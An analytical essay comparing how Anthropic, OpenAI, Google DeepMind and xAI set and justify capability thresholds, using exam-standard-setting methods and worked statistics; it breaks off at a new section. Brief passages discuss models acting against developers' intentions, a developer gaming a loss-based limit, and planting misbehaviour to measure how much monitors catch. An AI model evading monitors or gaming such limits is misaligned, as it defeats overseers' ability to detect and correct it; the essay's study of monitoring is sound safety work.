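OpenAI comes closer to describing how it sets thresholds. For each area it tracks, the company develops a threat model, an account of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm, and bases the thresholds on it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews and approves these threat models. The wider process, which OpenAI calls a "holistic risk assessment", draws on the company's own research and, "where appropriate", on feedback from academics, independent specialists, the US government and industry bodies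 such as the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies founded.

"Holistic" describes an attitude more than a method. A second Angoff panel can repeat the first one's steps so that the board can compare the two results, but nobody could repeat OpenAI's process from its description. OpenAI doesn't state in the framework how many outside specialists commented on the biology threshold, whether any of them thought it too high, or whether it changed anything as a result.

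OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the advisory group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew. OpenAI writes that the group provides "a diversity of perspectives", but it doesn't specify the group's size, the expertise required or any rule on conflicts of interest. The group makes recommendations, and leadership makes every final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". Under the written rules, a board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

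The outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* predicted that neither the group nor the board would successfully resist a determined leadership. The rules alone can't confirm or refute this. The commentary also described a better-documented problem. OpenAI's first framework promised independent third-party audits of its evaluation results, and according to the commentary OpenAI ignored the promise. The current version provides for outside evaluation when OpenAI thinks a model warrants it, which the commentary called weaker but more honest.

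It is also now unclear who maintains the framework. In the 2023 version, OpenAI made its Preparedness team responsible for maintaining the document and recommending changes. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. If the reasons for OpenAI's thresholds exist mainly in the memories of people who were there, a reorganisation could lose them, which is why Zieky and Perie want organisers to write everything down.

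OpenAI's most important verdict so far shows the same pattern. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the Critical cyber level, citing test results and "expert assessments". It confirmed this in September and described several of the tests in some detail. Neither post names the experts or explains which body reached the verdict. In *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, Coulton (2025) reported that the company would seek outside advice by setting up a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders. They would be well qualified to judge where a cyber threshold belongs, but OpenAI announced the council as an advisory group to work with its teams.

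Google DeepMind's record is thinner. The company states that it draws on research and industry forums when it identifies risks. These are sensible places to start, and they make it less likely that the company will overlook a danger others have noticed. But in citing them, the company does not identify who set its thresholds, just as an exam board would not identify its judges by saying it had read the literature and attended conferences.

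### What the change logs record

Change logs are some of the best procedural evidence available, because the companies write them when they make the changes and outsiders can compare them with the policy text. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023. Its update page links to marked-up copies that show every altered word for several of the smaller revisions, but not for the two large rewrites of October 2024 and February 2026. OpenAI's changes of April 2025 were the first since it released its framework in December 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

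The reasons in these logs vary a good deal in quality:

| Date | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic turns its autonomous replication threshold into a checkpoint | The ability, at the level first chosen, doesn't call for the stricter safeguards |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than the ASL-3 safeguards |
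| April 2025 | OpenAI moves autonomous replication to a list of research topics | The threat model is not mature enough |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion | It doesn't fit the definition of severe harm, and many of the solutions lie with society |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rewords its novel-weapons threshold | To track the threat better |

Anthropic is most candid in the log's first entry, where it admitted that it had set the original threshold before it understood the threat. When a model reaches the checkpoint, Anthropic tests it further and speeds up work on stronger safeguards. In the log, Anthropic doesn't describe the analysis that changed its mind or specify what level of self-replication would be dangerous.

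Six months later OpenAI came to a similar view. It broke up its old "model autonomy" category, kept self-improvement as a tracked risk, and moved autonomous replication to the research list. Both companies found that they had no good basis for a threshold, but their agreement is only weak evidence that either decision was reasonable, because they read each other's frameworks. OpenAI cites Anthropic's revised policy as the parallel for two of its new reports.

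When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2024, it also published a list of times it had fallen short of the first version. One set of evaluations had finished three days late. The company had also replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without amending the policy, which on one reading it was required to do. Without the list, outsiders would probably never have learned of either lapse. Anthropic responded by tracking compliance more closely and changing both rules. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed testing, and it rewrote the ambiguous passage. Both changes are defensible, but they also moved the rules towards what the company had been doing.

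The March 2025 update added the threshold for state weapons programmes and split the existing threshold for automated research into two. Anthropic said the changes were meant to show where the next level of safeguards would begin. That explains why it wanted another threshold above the existing one, but not why the new one concerned "moderately resourced" states instead of poor ones or large terrorist groups. Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was developing models at the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

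The policy no longer includes the state-programme threshold. The current threshold for novel weapons concerns teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. What happened in between is hard to trace from the log, which describes the February 2026 rewrite in one sentence and links to a separate explanation.

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation for dropping persuasion, and it drew a more detailed objection. The old Critical level described a model persuasive enough to "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their interests. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but denied that this excused OpenAI. He also put the company's argument to o3, OpenAI's own model at the time. Its reply described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as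 a research topic. A chatbot's opinion is weak evidence, but the exchange does show that publishing a reason allows outsiders to dispute it.

### Moving a line when a result is near

A company that moves a threshold after it has seen a model's results, or when it can guess them, needs a stronger justification than one that does so years ahead. Suppose specialists agree only that a threshold belongs somewhere between 40 and 60 on a certain test, and a new model scores 55. If the company had set the threshold in advance, at a random point in that range, there would be a 75% chance that the model was over it. If the company sets the threshold after seeing the score, it can choose 58, which guarantees that the model falls below the threshold, and it can defend 58 as well as any other number in the range. This can happen without bad faith, because people who want to release a model will tend to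 find the case for 58 more persuasive than they would have a month earlier.

Exam boards also use results when they show an Angoff panel how many candidates would pass at a proposed mark. But those judges see the effect on thousands of people they don't know, whereas an AI company is assessing a single model that it built and hopes to sell. The exam organisers also keep the judges' estimates from before and after they see the results.

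Anthropic reworded its novel-weapons threshold on 26 May 2026. Two weeks later, on 9 June, it launched the two models announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Testing was probably well under way when the wording changed. The timing doesn't prove that any result prompted the revision, since an honest improvement could also have come then. But because of the timing, readers need a fuller explanation than the single clause in the log, where Anthropic writes that the new version will "better track the threat model of concern".

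Mowshowitz objected that the new wording narrows the threshold, but he accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario. Anthropic's implicit answer to his objection is that it believes scarce expertise is the main barrier, which would make other kinds of help much less important. The log contains no evidence for that belief and no examples of anything the old wording wrongly caught or missed.

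In practice, the change does not seem to have made Anthropic less careful. Mowshowitz thought the evidence published with Mythos 5 looked like substantial help with biology, and that Anthropic had "moved some goalposts" in interpreting it. But he also observed that the company took the problem very seriously and imposed strict filters on biological requests. More generally, he takes the frameworks seriously but no longer literally. He expects a company to amend or otherwise get round a threshold if a model crosses it in a technical but harmless way, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if the wording doesn't cover it. He thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions about which models to release have looked good so far.

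Mowshowitz argues that the wording matters even to a reader who shares that view, because companies wrote these frameworks to agree in advance on what to do, before they were in a hurry to release something. He wants them to honour a threshold even when they think a particular model should not count. He would let companies loosen thresholds, since a company that can never loosen a rule will avoid writing a strict one. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made while a decision is pending, and some willingness to make real sacrifices.

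Companies could meet a higher standard with fairly little effort. When a threshold changes shortly before a release, the company could publish the verdict under both the old and the new wording. Matching verdicts would remove the suspicion that the企 change was made to allow the release, and differing ones would show readers what effect it had. The company could also justify the change with evidence unrelated to the model awaiting a decision, and get the agreement of someone who does not gain from the release. Anthropic partly does the last of these by consulting the Trust, but the Trust can't block a change because the board only has to consult it.

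Anthropic explained one late change properly. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the list of people that its ASL-3 security had to stop. The change concerned safeguards and not a capability threshold, but Anthropic gave two specific arguments for it in the log. The first was that the main danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. The second was that few employees were capable of stealing a model, so they made little difference to the risk. Both claims are specific enough for an outsider to dispute, unlike the reason for the 2026 rewording.

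OpenAI did not change its threshold. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before it had done so. Whether by choice or because the model arrived early, the company judged Astra against a threshold it had set sixteen months before, just as exam candidates should be judged against a pass mark set in advance.

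OpenAI had never specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, and its guideline was to halt development until it had. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described new security and monitoring requirements, a two-week pause in some training, and a plan to revise the framework. Only two weeks after announcing most of the standard, the company judged that its own model, Astra, had met it and that the safeguards were good enough for release. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* explained that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

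xAI withdrew thresholds before they took effect. Some that had been in the draft of its framework were missing from the finished version of August 2025, which relies instead on its two conditions about refusals and honesty. Companies publish drafts in order to change them, so this is less serious than abandoning a line already in force. All the same, a threshold that a company considers and rejects tells outsiders something about how much risk it will accept, and the reasons for rejecting it deserve the same scrutiny as the reasons for a threshold that it keeps.

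### What the law asks for

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30days. The developer must therefore justify moving a threshold, but the Act does not require it to justify the original one.

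The act may also discourage precision. Developers must comply with their own frameworks, and a numerical threshold is easier for a regulator to enforce than a vague one, so a company's lawyers could reasonably prefer the word "significantly" to a number.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must describe and justify how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each type of risk, they normally define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that their model has not reached. They must also allow a safety margin and explain why using the tiers this way keeps the risk acceptable. This comes close to Kane's second assumption, that a standard must be reasonable for the decision it serves. However, signatories send the full framework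 to the EU's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary.

OpenAI wrote a single document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to satisfy both regimes. In Europe it serves as the public summary of a longer text, so EU regulators may hold a fuller justification. In the post introducing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its main policy.

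The compliance document discloses some things that the voluntary framework leaves out. OpenAI explains that, as a safety margin, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also states that some of its tests can only help show that a model is below a threshold, and that a high score on them does not establish that the model has crossed it. The document gives examples of what a model at each tier could do. OpenAI also lists who may propose changes, including the advisory group, the head of Preparedness and the general counsel, and puts its legal department in charge of the process.

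OpenAI says almost nothing new about how it chose the thresholds. It repeats the phrase "holistic risk assessment", and the sentence about outside experts now begins with "may". It refers the reader back to the Preparedness Framework for the details of who decides on a release. OpenAI writes that its tiers for cyberattacks seek to "quantify" a model's abilities and that it uses them as measurable thresholds, which echoes the Code's requirements, but the published tiers contain no quantities.

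Comparing the two documents gives some evidence that OpenAI did not calculate its thresholds from the amount of harm it wanted to prevent. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The compliance document follows California's definition of a catastrophe and covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a financial figure at least a hundred times smaller. Yet its second and third tiers for biology and cybersecurity repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. Thresholds calculated from the amount of harm should have changed when that amount changed so much.

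OpenAI has not made this argument, but it could reply that the same ability leads to both sizes of disaster. A novice who can make a known pathogen might kill 60 people or 6,000, depending on luck, so the earliest sensible warning point could be the same in both cases. This is plausible for biology but harder to believe for cyberattacks, where human criminals can readily cause a billion dollars of damage but not hundreds of billions.

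OpenAI dropped its persuasion category in 2025, but its compliance document now covers the related risk of harmful manipulation because the EU's Code names it. OpenAI describes its work on this risk as exploratory and sets no tiers for it. It argues that monitoring after release deals with such risks better than testing beforehand.

### How much has to stay secret

Companies have good reasons to withhold some of the record. A detailed account of the reasons for a threshold could show an attacker which step in making a weapon is hardest and what kind of help would overcome it. Anthropic allows itself to redact Risk Reports to meet legal obligations and to protect intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Since July 2026 it has shared the complete reports with at least 200 employees, rather than all staff with ordinary clearance, because some information important to the risk assessment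 is highly sensitive. Much of the relevant knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, so a company that published its reasoning about them could break the law.

These reasons apply to the content of the tests and the details of the threat. They don't obviously apply to the process. Exam boards face a version of the same problem, since anyone who publishes the questions ruins the exam, and they manage it by keeping the questions secret while documenting the panel, the method and the ratings. An AI company could do likewise and publish the following without describing a single laboratory step:

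- how many people advised on a threshold, in which fields, and how many of them worked for the company
- how the company chose them, and what financial interests they had
- the exact question they answered, and whether they answered alone before discussing it
- the spread of their answers, and how far it changed after discussion
- whether they knew how any current model had performed

The spread of answers would be especially informative. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold for biology doesn't specify whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Suppose a company asked nine specialists what share of novices would have to succeed with a model's help before it needed strong safeguards, and they answered 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The median is 2%, but the highest answer is 500 times the lowest. If trials suggested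 that a new model would enable 5% of novices, it would be above five specialists' thresholds, exactly at one's and below the other three's. Publishing the answers would show readers where the company had set its threshold and how much qualified people disagreed about it, without telling a would-be attacker anything useful.

Anthropic already publishes similar numbers. According to Mowshowitz, its August 2026 Risk Report estimated a 1% to 10% chance that any one well-resourced group would try to develop a catastrophic new weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying these gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for a single group. Anthropic's overall range, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is ten times higher, as expected if there are about ten such groups. Mowshowitz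 thinks several of the figures are much too low. If a company can safely publish these estimates, it can also publish how many people produced them and how.

Publishing a record of who set a threshold can create real difficulties. Specialists in biological weapons may not want foreign intelligence services to know that they advise an AI company, and in a small field even a list of specialisms could identify them. A company could deal with this by listing only broad categories of expertise or by waiting a year to publish. It might also worry about lawsuits, because a record showing that three of its nine advisers wanted a lower threshold could be used against it in court after an accident. That worry is understandable, but withholding the record for that reason protects the company rather than the public.

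If even the process for setting thresholds is too sensitive to publish, an independent reviewer could examine it in confidence. Anthropic's rules for external review already cover most of what this would require. Reviewers see a nearly complete report, can publish their disagreements, and judge whether the redactions are reasonable. They must address whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with it, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. Anthropic could also ask them whether the thresholds are in the right place.

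## Internal evidence: how firmly test results settle whether a threshold is reached

A company that had fully documented how it chose a threshold would still have to show that different people applying it to the same model reach the same verdict. Exam boards can check for such agreement by looking at the spread of their judges' totals. An AI company could give two groups of qualified people the same threshold wording and test results, have the groups work separately, and compare their verdicts.

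Judging a single model would reveal little, because two groups that flipped coins would agree half the time. But the company also has results from its older models, and it could invent more files to enlarge the sample. Suppose each group judges 20 files. Both groups find the threshold crossed in five and not crossed in 11. They disagree on the other four, with each group saying "crossed" for two of them. They agree on 80% of the files, but each group said "crossed" seven times, and two groups that assigned seven such verdicts at random would agree about 54.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.545) ÷ (1 − 0.545), or 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That would be uncomfortably low for a decision about biological weapons. The four disputed files would also help the company find the words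 in the threshold that caused the disagreement.

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework requires an exercise like this. Some system cards, the reports companies publish with new models, give a margin of error for a test result. This margin shows how much the score might vary, not how much qualified people disagree about the score at which danger begins.

Companies often express their final conclusion in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risks from sabotage and existing weapons "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons it gave the rating "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", which warns readers that the company is less sure. One specialist might take "very low" to mean one in a thousand and another one in a million, so both could accept the same rating while disagreeing about the risk. The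 numerical ranges in the August report leave less room for such differences in interpretation.

### Claude Opus 4 and the 2.8 mark

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could help people with a basic technical background make weapons. It had not established that the model could do this, and it called the step a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

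The evidence most like an exam was a trial of uplift, meaning how much a model's help improves people's performance on a task. In the trial described in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Two outside contractors supplied the participants, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. As of July 2025, the institute listed no such trial for any of the six other companies it compared, which included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

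Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that the control group scored 25% on average, plus or minus 13 points. People using Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day, averaged 42%, plus or minus 11 points, and people using Opus 4 averaged 63%, plus or minus 13 points. Anthropic divided each model group's average by the control group's to get an uplift of 1.7 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

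The card also states two pass marks. An uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. Anthropic attributes both figures to its threat modelling but does not show the calculation alongside them, so an outsider cannot tell why the lower mark is 2.8 instead of 2 or 4.

Opus 4 was acceptable by the lower mark of 2.8, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3, and the arithmetic supports that judgement. If the plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations among individual participants, and each group had nine members, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift of roughly 1.8 to 3.6, and 2.8 is well inside it. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives 1.2 to 2.5, entirely below the mark, and Anthropic left Sonnet 4 under its weaker safeguards. If the figures are standard errors instead,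 the intervals are far wider and the trial alone could not show that either model was below the mark.

A ratio also depends heavily on the scores of the control group, who did not use the model. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4's uplift would have been 2.9 and over the mark, with no change in the model's performance. No model could have reached the upper mark of 5 in this trial, because with a control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4. A harder task, on which the control group scored 10%, would have made an uplift of 5 possible.

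Anthropic's other tests gave mixed results. Specialists who probed Opus 4 for dangerous help noted "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process, according to The Stack, but also saw critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. On short computational biology tasks, Opus 4 did about as well as a model from three months earlier. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, reported that Opus 4 had outperformed earlier models at advising novices. A different group of judges could have given more weight to the errors and reached the opposite decision.

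The decision was still sensible because wrongly leaving the safeguards off would have been worse than wrongly applying them. Anthropic would have been giving novices help with weapons, whereas unneeded safeguards would only have meant unnecessary refusals for some legitimate users on a narrow range of topics. A board that worries more about passing a bad pilot than failing a good one reasons in the same way, and it does not need a precise result to do so.

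### OpenAI's verdict on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, but it published no scores. A model reaches that level if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems or, given only a general goal, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish. OpenAI did not say which of these it could not rule out.

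On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and this time it described some of the results. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system. In both, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into complete attacks.

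A perfect score meets any pass mark the company could have chosen for that test, but it doesn't show how much harder a test the model could have passed. The second benchmark is recent enough to trust more, but its 20 tasks leave a wide margin of error. If a model solved 15 of them, the 95% interval for its success rate on similar tasks would run from about 53% to 89%. OpenAI's post gives neither a pass mark nor a margin of error for these tests. It also emphasizes the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, but a large lead over a model below the threshold is only indirect evidence that the new model is above it.

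The expert assessments are better evidence because the experts used real systems, which are what the threshold concerns. It is unclear how far two successes go towards "many". One judge might reason that a model able to defeat both the browser and the operating system could probably defeat others. Another might want to see ten systems of different kinds before agreeing. The wording allows either reading, and a second panel would have shown how common each one is among specialists. OpenAI had said in August that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra's abilities, but its September post does not include a separate verdict from any of them.

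OpenAI's conclusion at least had consequences it would presumably have preferred to avoid. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company restricted the model's strongest cyber abilities and warned customers that its new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A company that reads an ambiguous threshold against its own commercial interest deserves more trust than one that reads it in its own favor. But that doesn't make the reading repeatable, and the next ambiguous result may come when the company is under more pressure to release.

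### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind handles doubt about whether a model has reached a Critical Capability Level by setting a lower alert threshold for its early-warning tests. This is meant to give the company time to prepare before a later model reaches the critical level. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. It judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but thought a successor might do so within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards. In November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level.

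The alert threshold works much like an exam's cut score, because it ties a test result to a definite action. Reaching it commits the company only to investigating further and preparing, so a false alarm does little harm and the company can set the threshold low. This is a better use of a rough test than deciding whether a model is dangerous.

The alert can't settle the later verdict on whether a model has reached the level itself, though. Once one model has reached the alert, more capable successors will normally reach it too, so it gives the company no new information. The verdict then depends on whether the model fits a written description, and judges can disagree about that, just as they can at Anthropic or OpenAI. A company also can't measure how far the alert is from the level. It can place an alert ten points below another score, but not a measured distance below a phrase such as "severe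 harm". It could learn something about the distance afterwards by recording how many months and model versions pass between the alert and the verdict that a model has reached the level.

### What a safety margin has to cover

A safety margin is one way to act on the uncertainty that a standard error describes. With the Angoff panel's mean of 65 and standard error of 1.6, a board worried about unsafe pilots might add two standard errors and require 68. An AI company moves its trigger the other way, to a lower score. Its margin has to allow for chance variation in the test, improvement in models before the next round of testing, and ability that the test failed to bring out.

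Weak testing methods bias results towards underestimating a model's capability. In its 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as giving a model several attempts and keeping the best, or prompting it to reason step by step. It thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. In principle, though, the effect can be considerable. A model that succeeds on 10% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. An attacker who can recognise a good answer will keep trying, so the 65% figure may better reflect the danger. Repeating the flawed test would reduce its standard error but would not correct the underestimate.

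Anthropic's old sixfold buffer was meant to let the company keep training between tests without crossing the danger line, because a model would have to grow six times in scale to reach it. To turn that buffer into a test score, Anthropic would have needed to know how quickly scores rise with scale. Suppose danger begins at 80 on some test and each doubling of scale adds 8 points. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, or 21 points, so the company should act at 59. If a doubling might add anything from 4 to 15 points, the right trigger could be anywhere from 41 to 70, and the company would have to guess.

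Anthropic admitted in the same review that it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". It considered this acceptable while abilities were rising fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions later. Dropping a figure it could not support was more honest than keeping it, but nobody outside the company can now check whether a model is far enough from the threshold, because the required distance is not stated. A company can also wait to see the result before deciding how large the gap must be.

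### Acting when in doubt

Anthropic and OpenAI partly replaced the fixed margin with a rule about doubt when they treated Opus 4 and Astra as having reached the threshold because they couldn't rule it out. The rule is useful because, unlike a fixed margin, it leaves more room for error when the company is less sure of a model's ability. Suppose danger begins at 60 and a company wants to be 95% sure that a model's true ability is below that. With a standard error of 5 points, it has to apply safeguards at any score above about 52. If it improves the test and cuts the standard error to 2, it can wait until about 57. A company with poor tests has to apply costly safeguards sooner, which gives it a reason to build better tests. Under a rule that required proof of danger before safeguards, poor tests would let the company wait longer.

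This only works if the company decides in advance how sure it has to be. With the same standard error of 5, a company that required only 80% confidence would act at about 56 instead of 52. A model that scored 54 would get the stronger safeguards only under the stricter standard, though both companies could truthfully claim to act whenever they couldn't rule out danger. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework gives a figure for the confidence required. A figure would keep the meaning of "rule out" from changing between releases, though the company would still have to judge where danger begins.

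Acting early can delay work and use a lot of computing power, as Astra's case showed. OpenAI confirmed its verdict 25 days after announcing its doubt. In that time it held back work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If later tests had cleared Astra, OpenAI would have borne much of this burden only because its test was imprecise. Since they did not, acting early gave the company almost a month of extra protection.

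The rule is also easier to follow when the next set of safeguards is ready, as Anthropic's ASL-3 protections were for Opus 4. When a threshold calls for safeguards that a company lacks or can't afford, the company has much more to lose from being in doubt and from admitting it. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out its automated research threshold had come to depend on assessments "more subjective than we would like". In response, it took a middle course between clearing a model and treating it as dangerous, writing an extra report on the risk of sabotage for each of its most capable models without declaring the threshold crossed.

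A company can also reach a verdict by comparing a model with one it has already assessed. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help with existing weapons but not with novel ones. It judged that the model's chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of the earlier Claude Mythos 5, and applied the same ASL-3 protections it had used for Claude Opus 4.8. Comparison is often easier than absolute judgement, which is why testing organisations link new versions of an exam to old ones. But small errors can add up over a series of comparisons. If a company ignores differences of less than 5 points, it could judge each of four successive models "no riskier" than the last, even though the fourth was almost 20 points above the model it started from. The company can prevent this by regularly checking new models against the original standard.

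### A precise scale without a line

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of threshold in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two suggested a shared yardstick, perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier.

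Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment. If it gives the three fragments that actually follow probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the cube root of their product is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. Lower values mean better prediction.

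This scale has several qualities that the frameworks' thresholds lack. Two teams with the same model and the same text should get nearly the same number, without having to agree on what "significant" means. The scale can also usually register progress after models have answered every question on a test, because they can still get a little better at predicting text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wanted developers to use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards, and he published OpenAI's figures even though they would help competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit.

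His most basic objection is that the number reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems by getting rewards for good results. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on loss and on a combined capability score. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, report these figures:

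| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Kaplan also argued that a developer could stay under a limit, giving up almost nothing, by adjusting its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. According to 凤凰网, he was also concerned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

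Zvi Mowshowitz raised the first of these problems before Kaplan replied. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's chart despite the nearly three years between them. He added that companies' scores aren't directly comparable, because companies divide text into fragments differently and train on different data. He still considered the measure highly useful, especially for following one company's models over time.

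Even if developers solved all these problems and every laboratory measured perplexity in the same way, they would still have to choose the number at which to stop. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose one. They also did not name anyone to check compliance. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki put GPT-4 at a loss of about 0.91 and wrote that a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expected further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. If he is right, Pachocki was recording what had already happened at 0.76 and had little basis for his forecast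 for 0.70.

Body mass index is as easy to calculate precisely as perplexity, but the US National Institutes of Health still needed evidence about illness to choose between a cutoff of 28 and one of 25. The equivalent for perplexity would be evidence about how some danger varies with loss. Altman and Brockman suggest where to look for it, since they want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

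A company could test this by planting misbehaviour in models at several levels of loss and counting how much of it the monitors catch. Suppose the monitors catch 99% at a loss of 0.75 and 90% at 0.70, and that models attempt 100 serious violations a day across all their users. The monitors would then miss one a day at the first level and ten at the second. To help it plan, the company could use its next model's loss to estimate how well the monitors will work. Whether to set the threshold at one missed violation a day, ten or some number in between would depend on how much harm each violation could do and how much risk the company is willing to accept.

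## External evidence: whether the thresholds match independent signs of danger

A licensing board can check its pass mark against how lawyers perform in practice, but an AI company has no comparable record of disasters for checking a threshold. The available substitutes are trials with volunteers, risk calculations, expert estimates, records of misuse and the thresholds other organisations have chosen.

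### Novices in a laboratory

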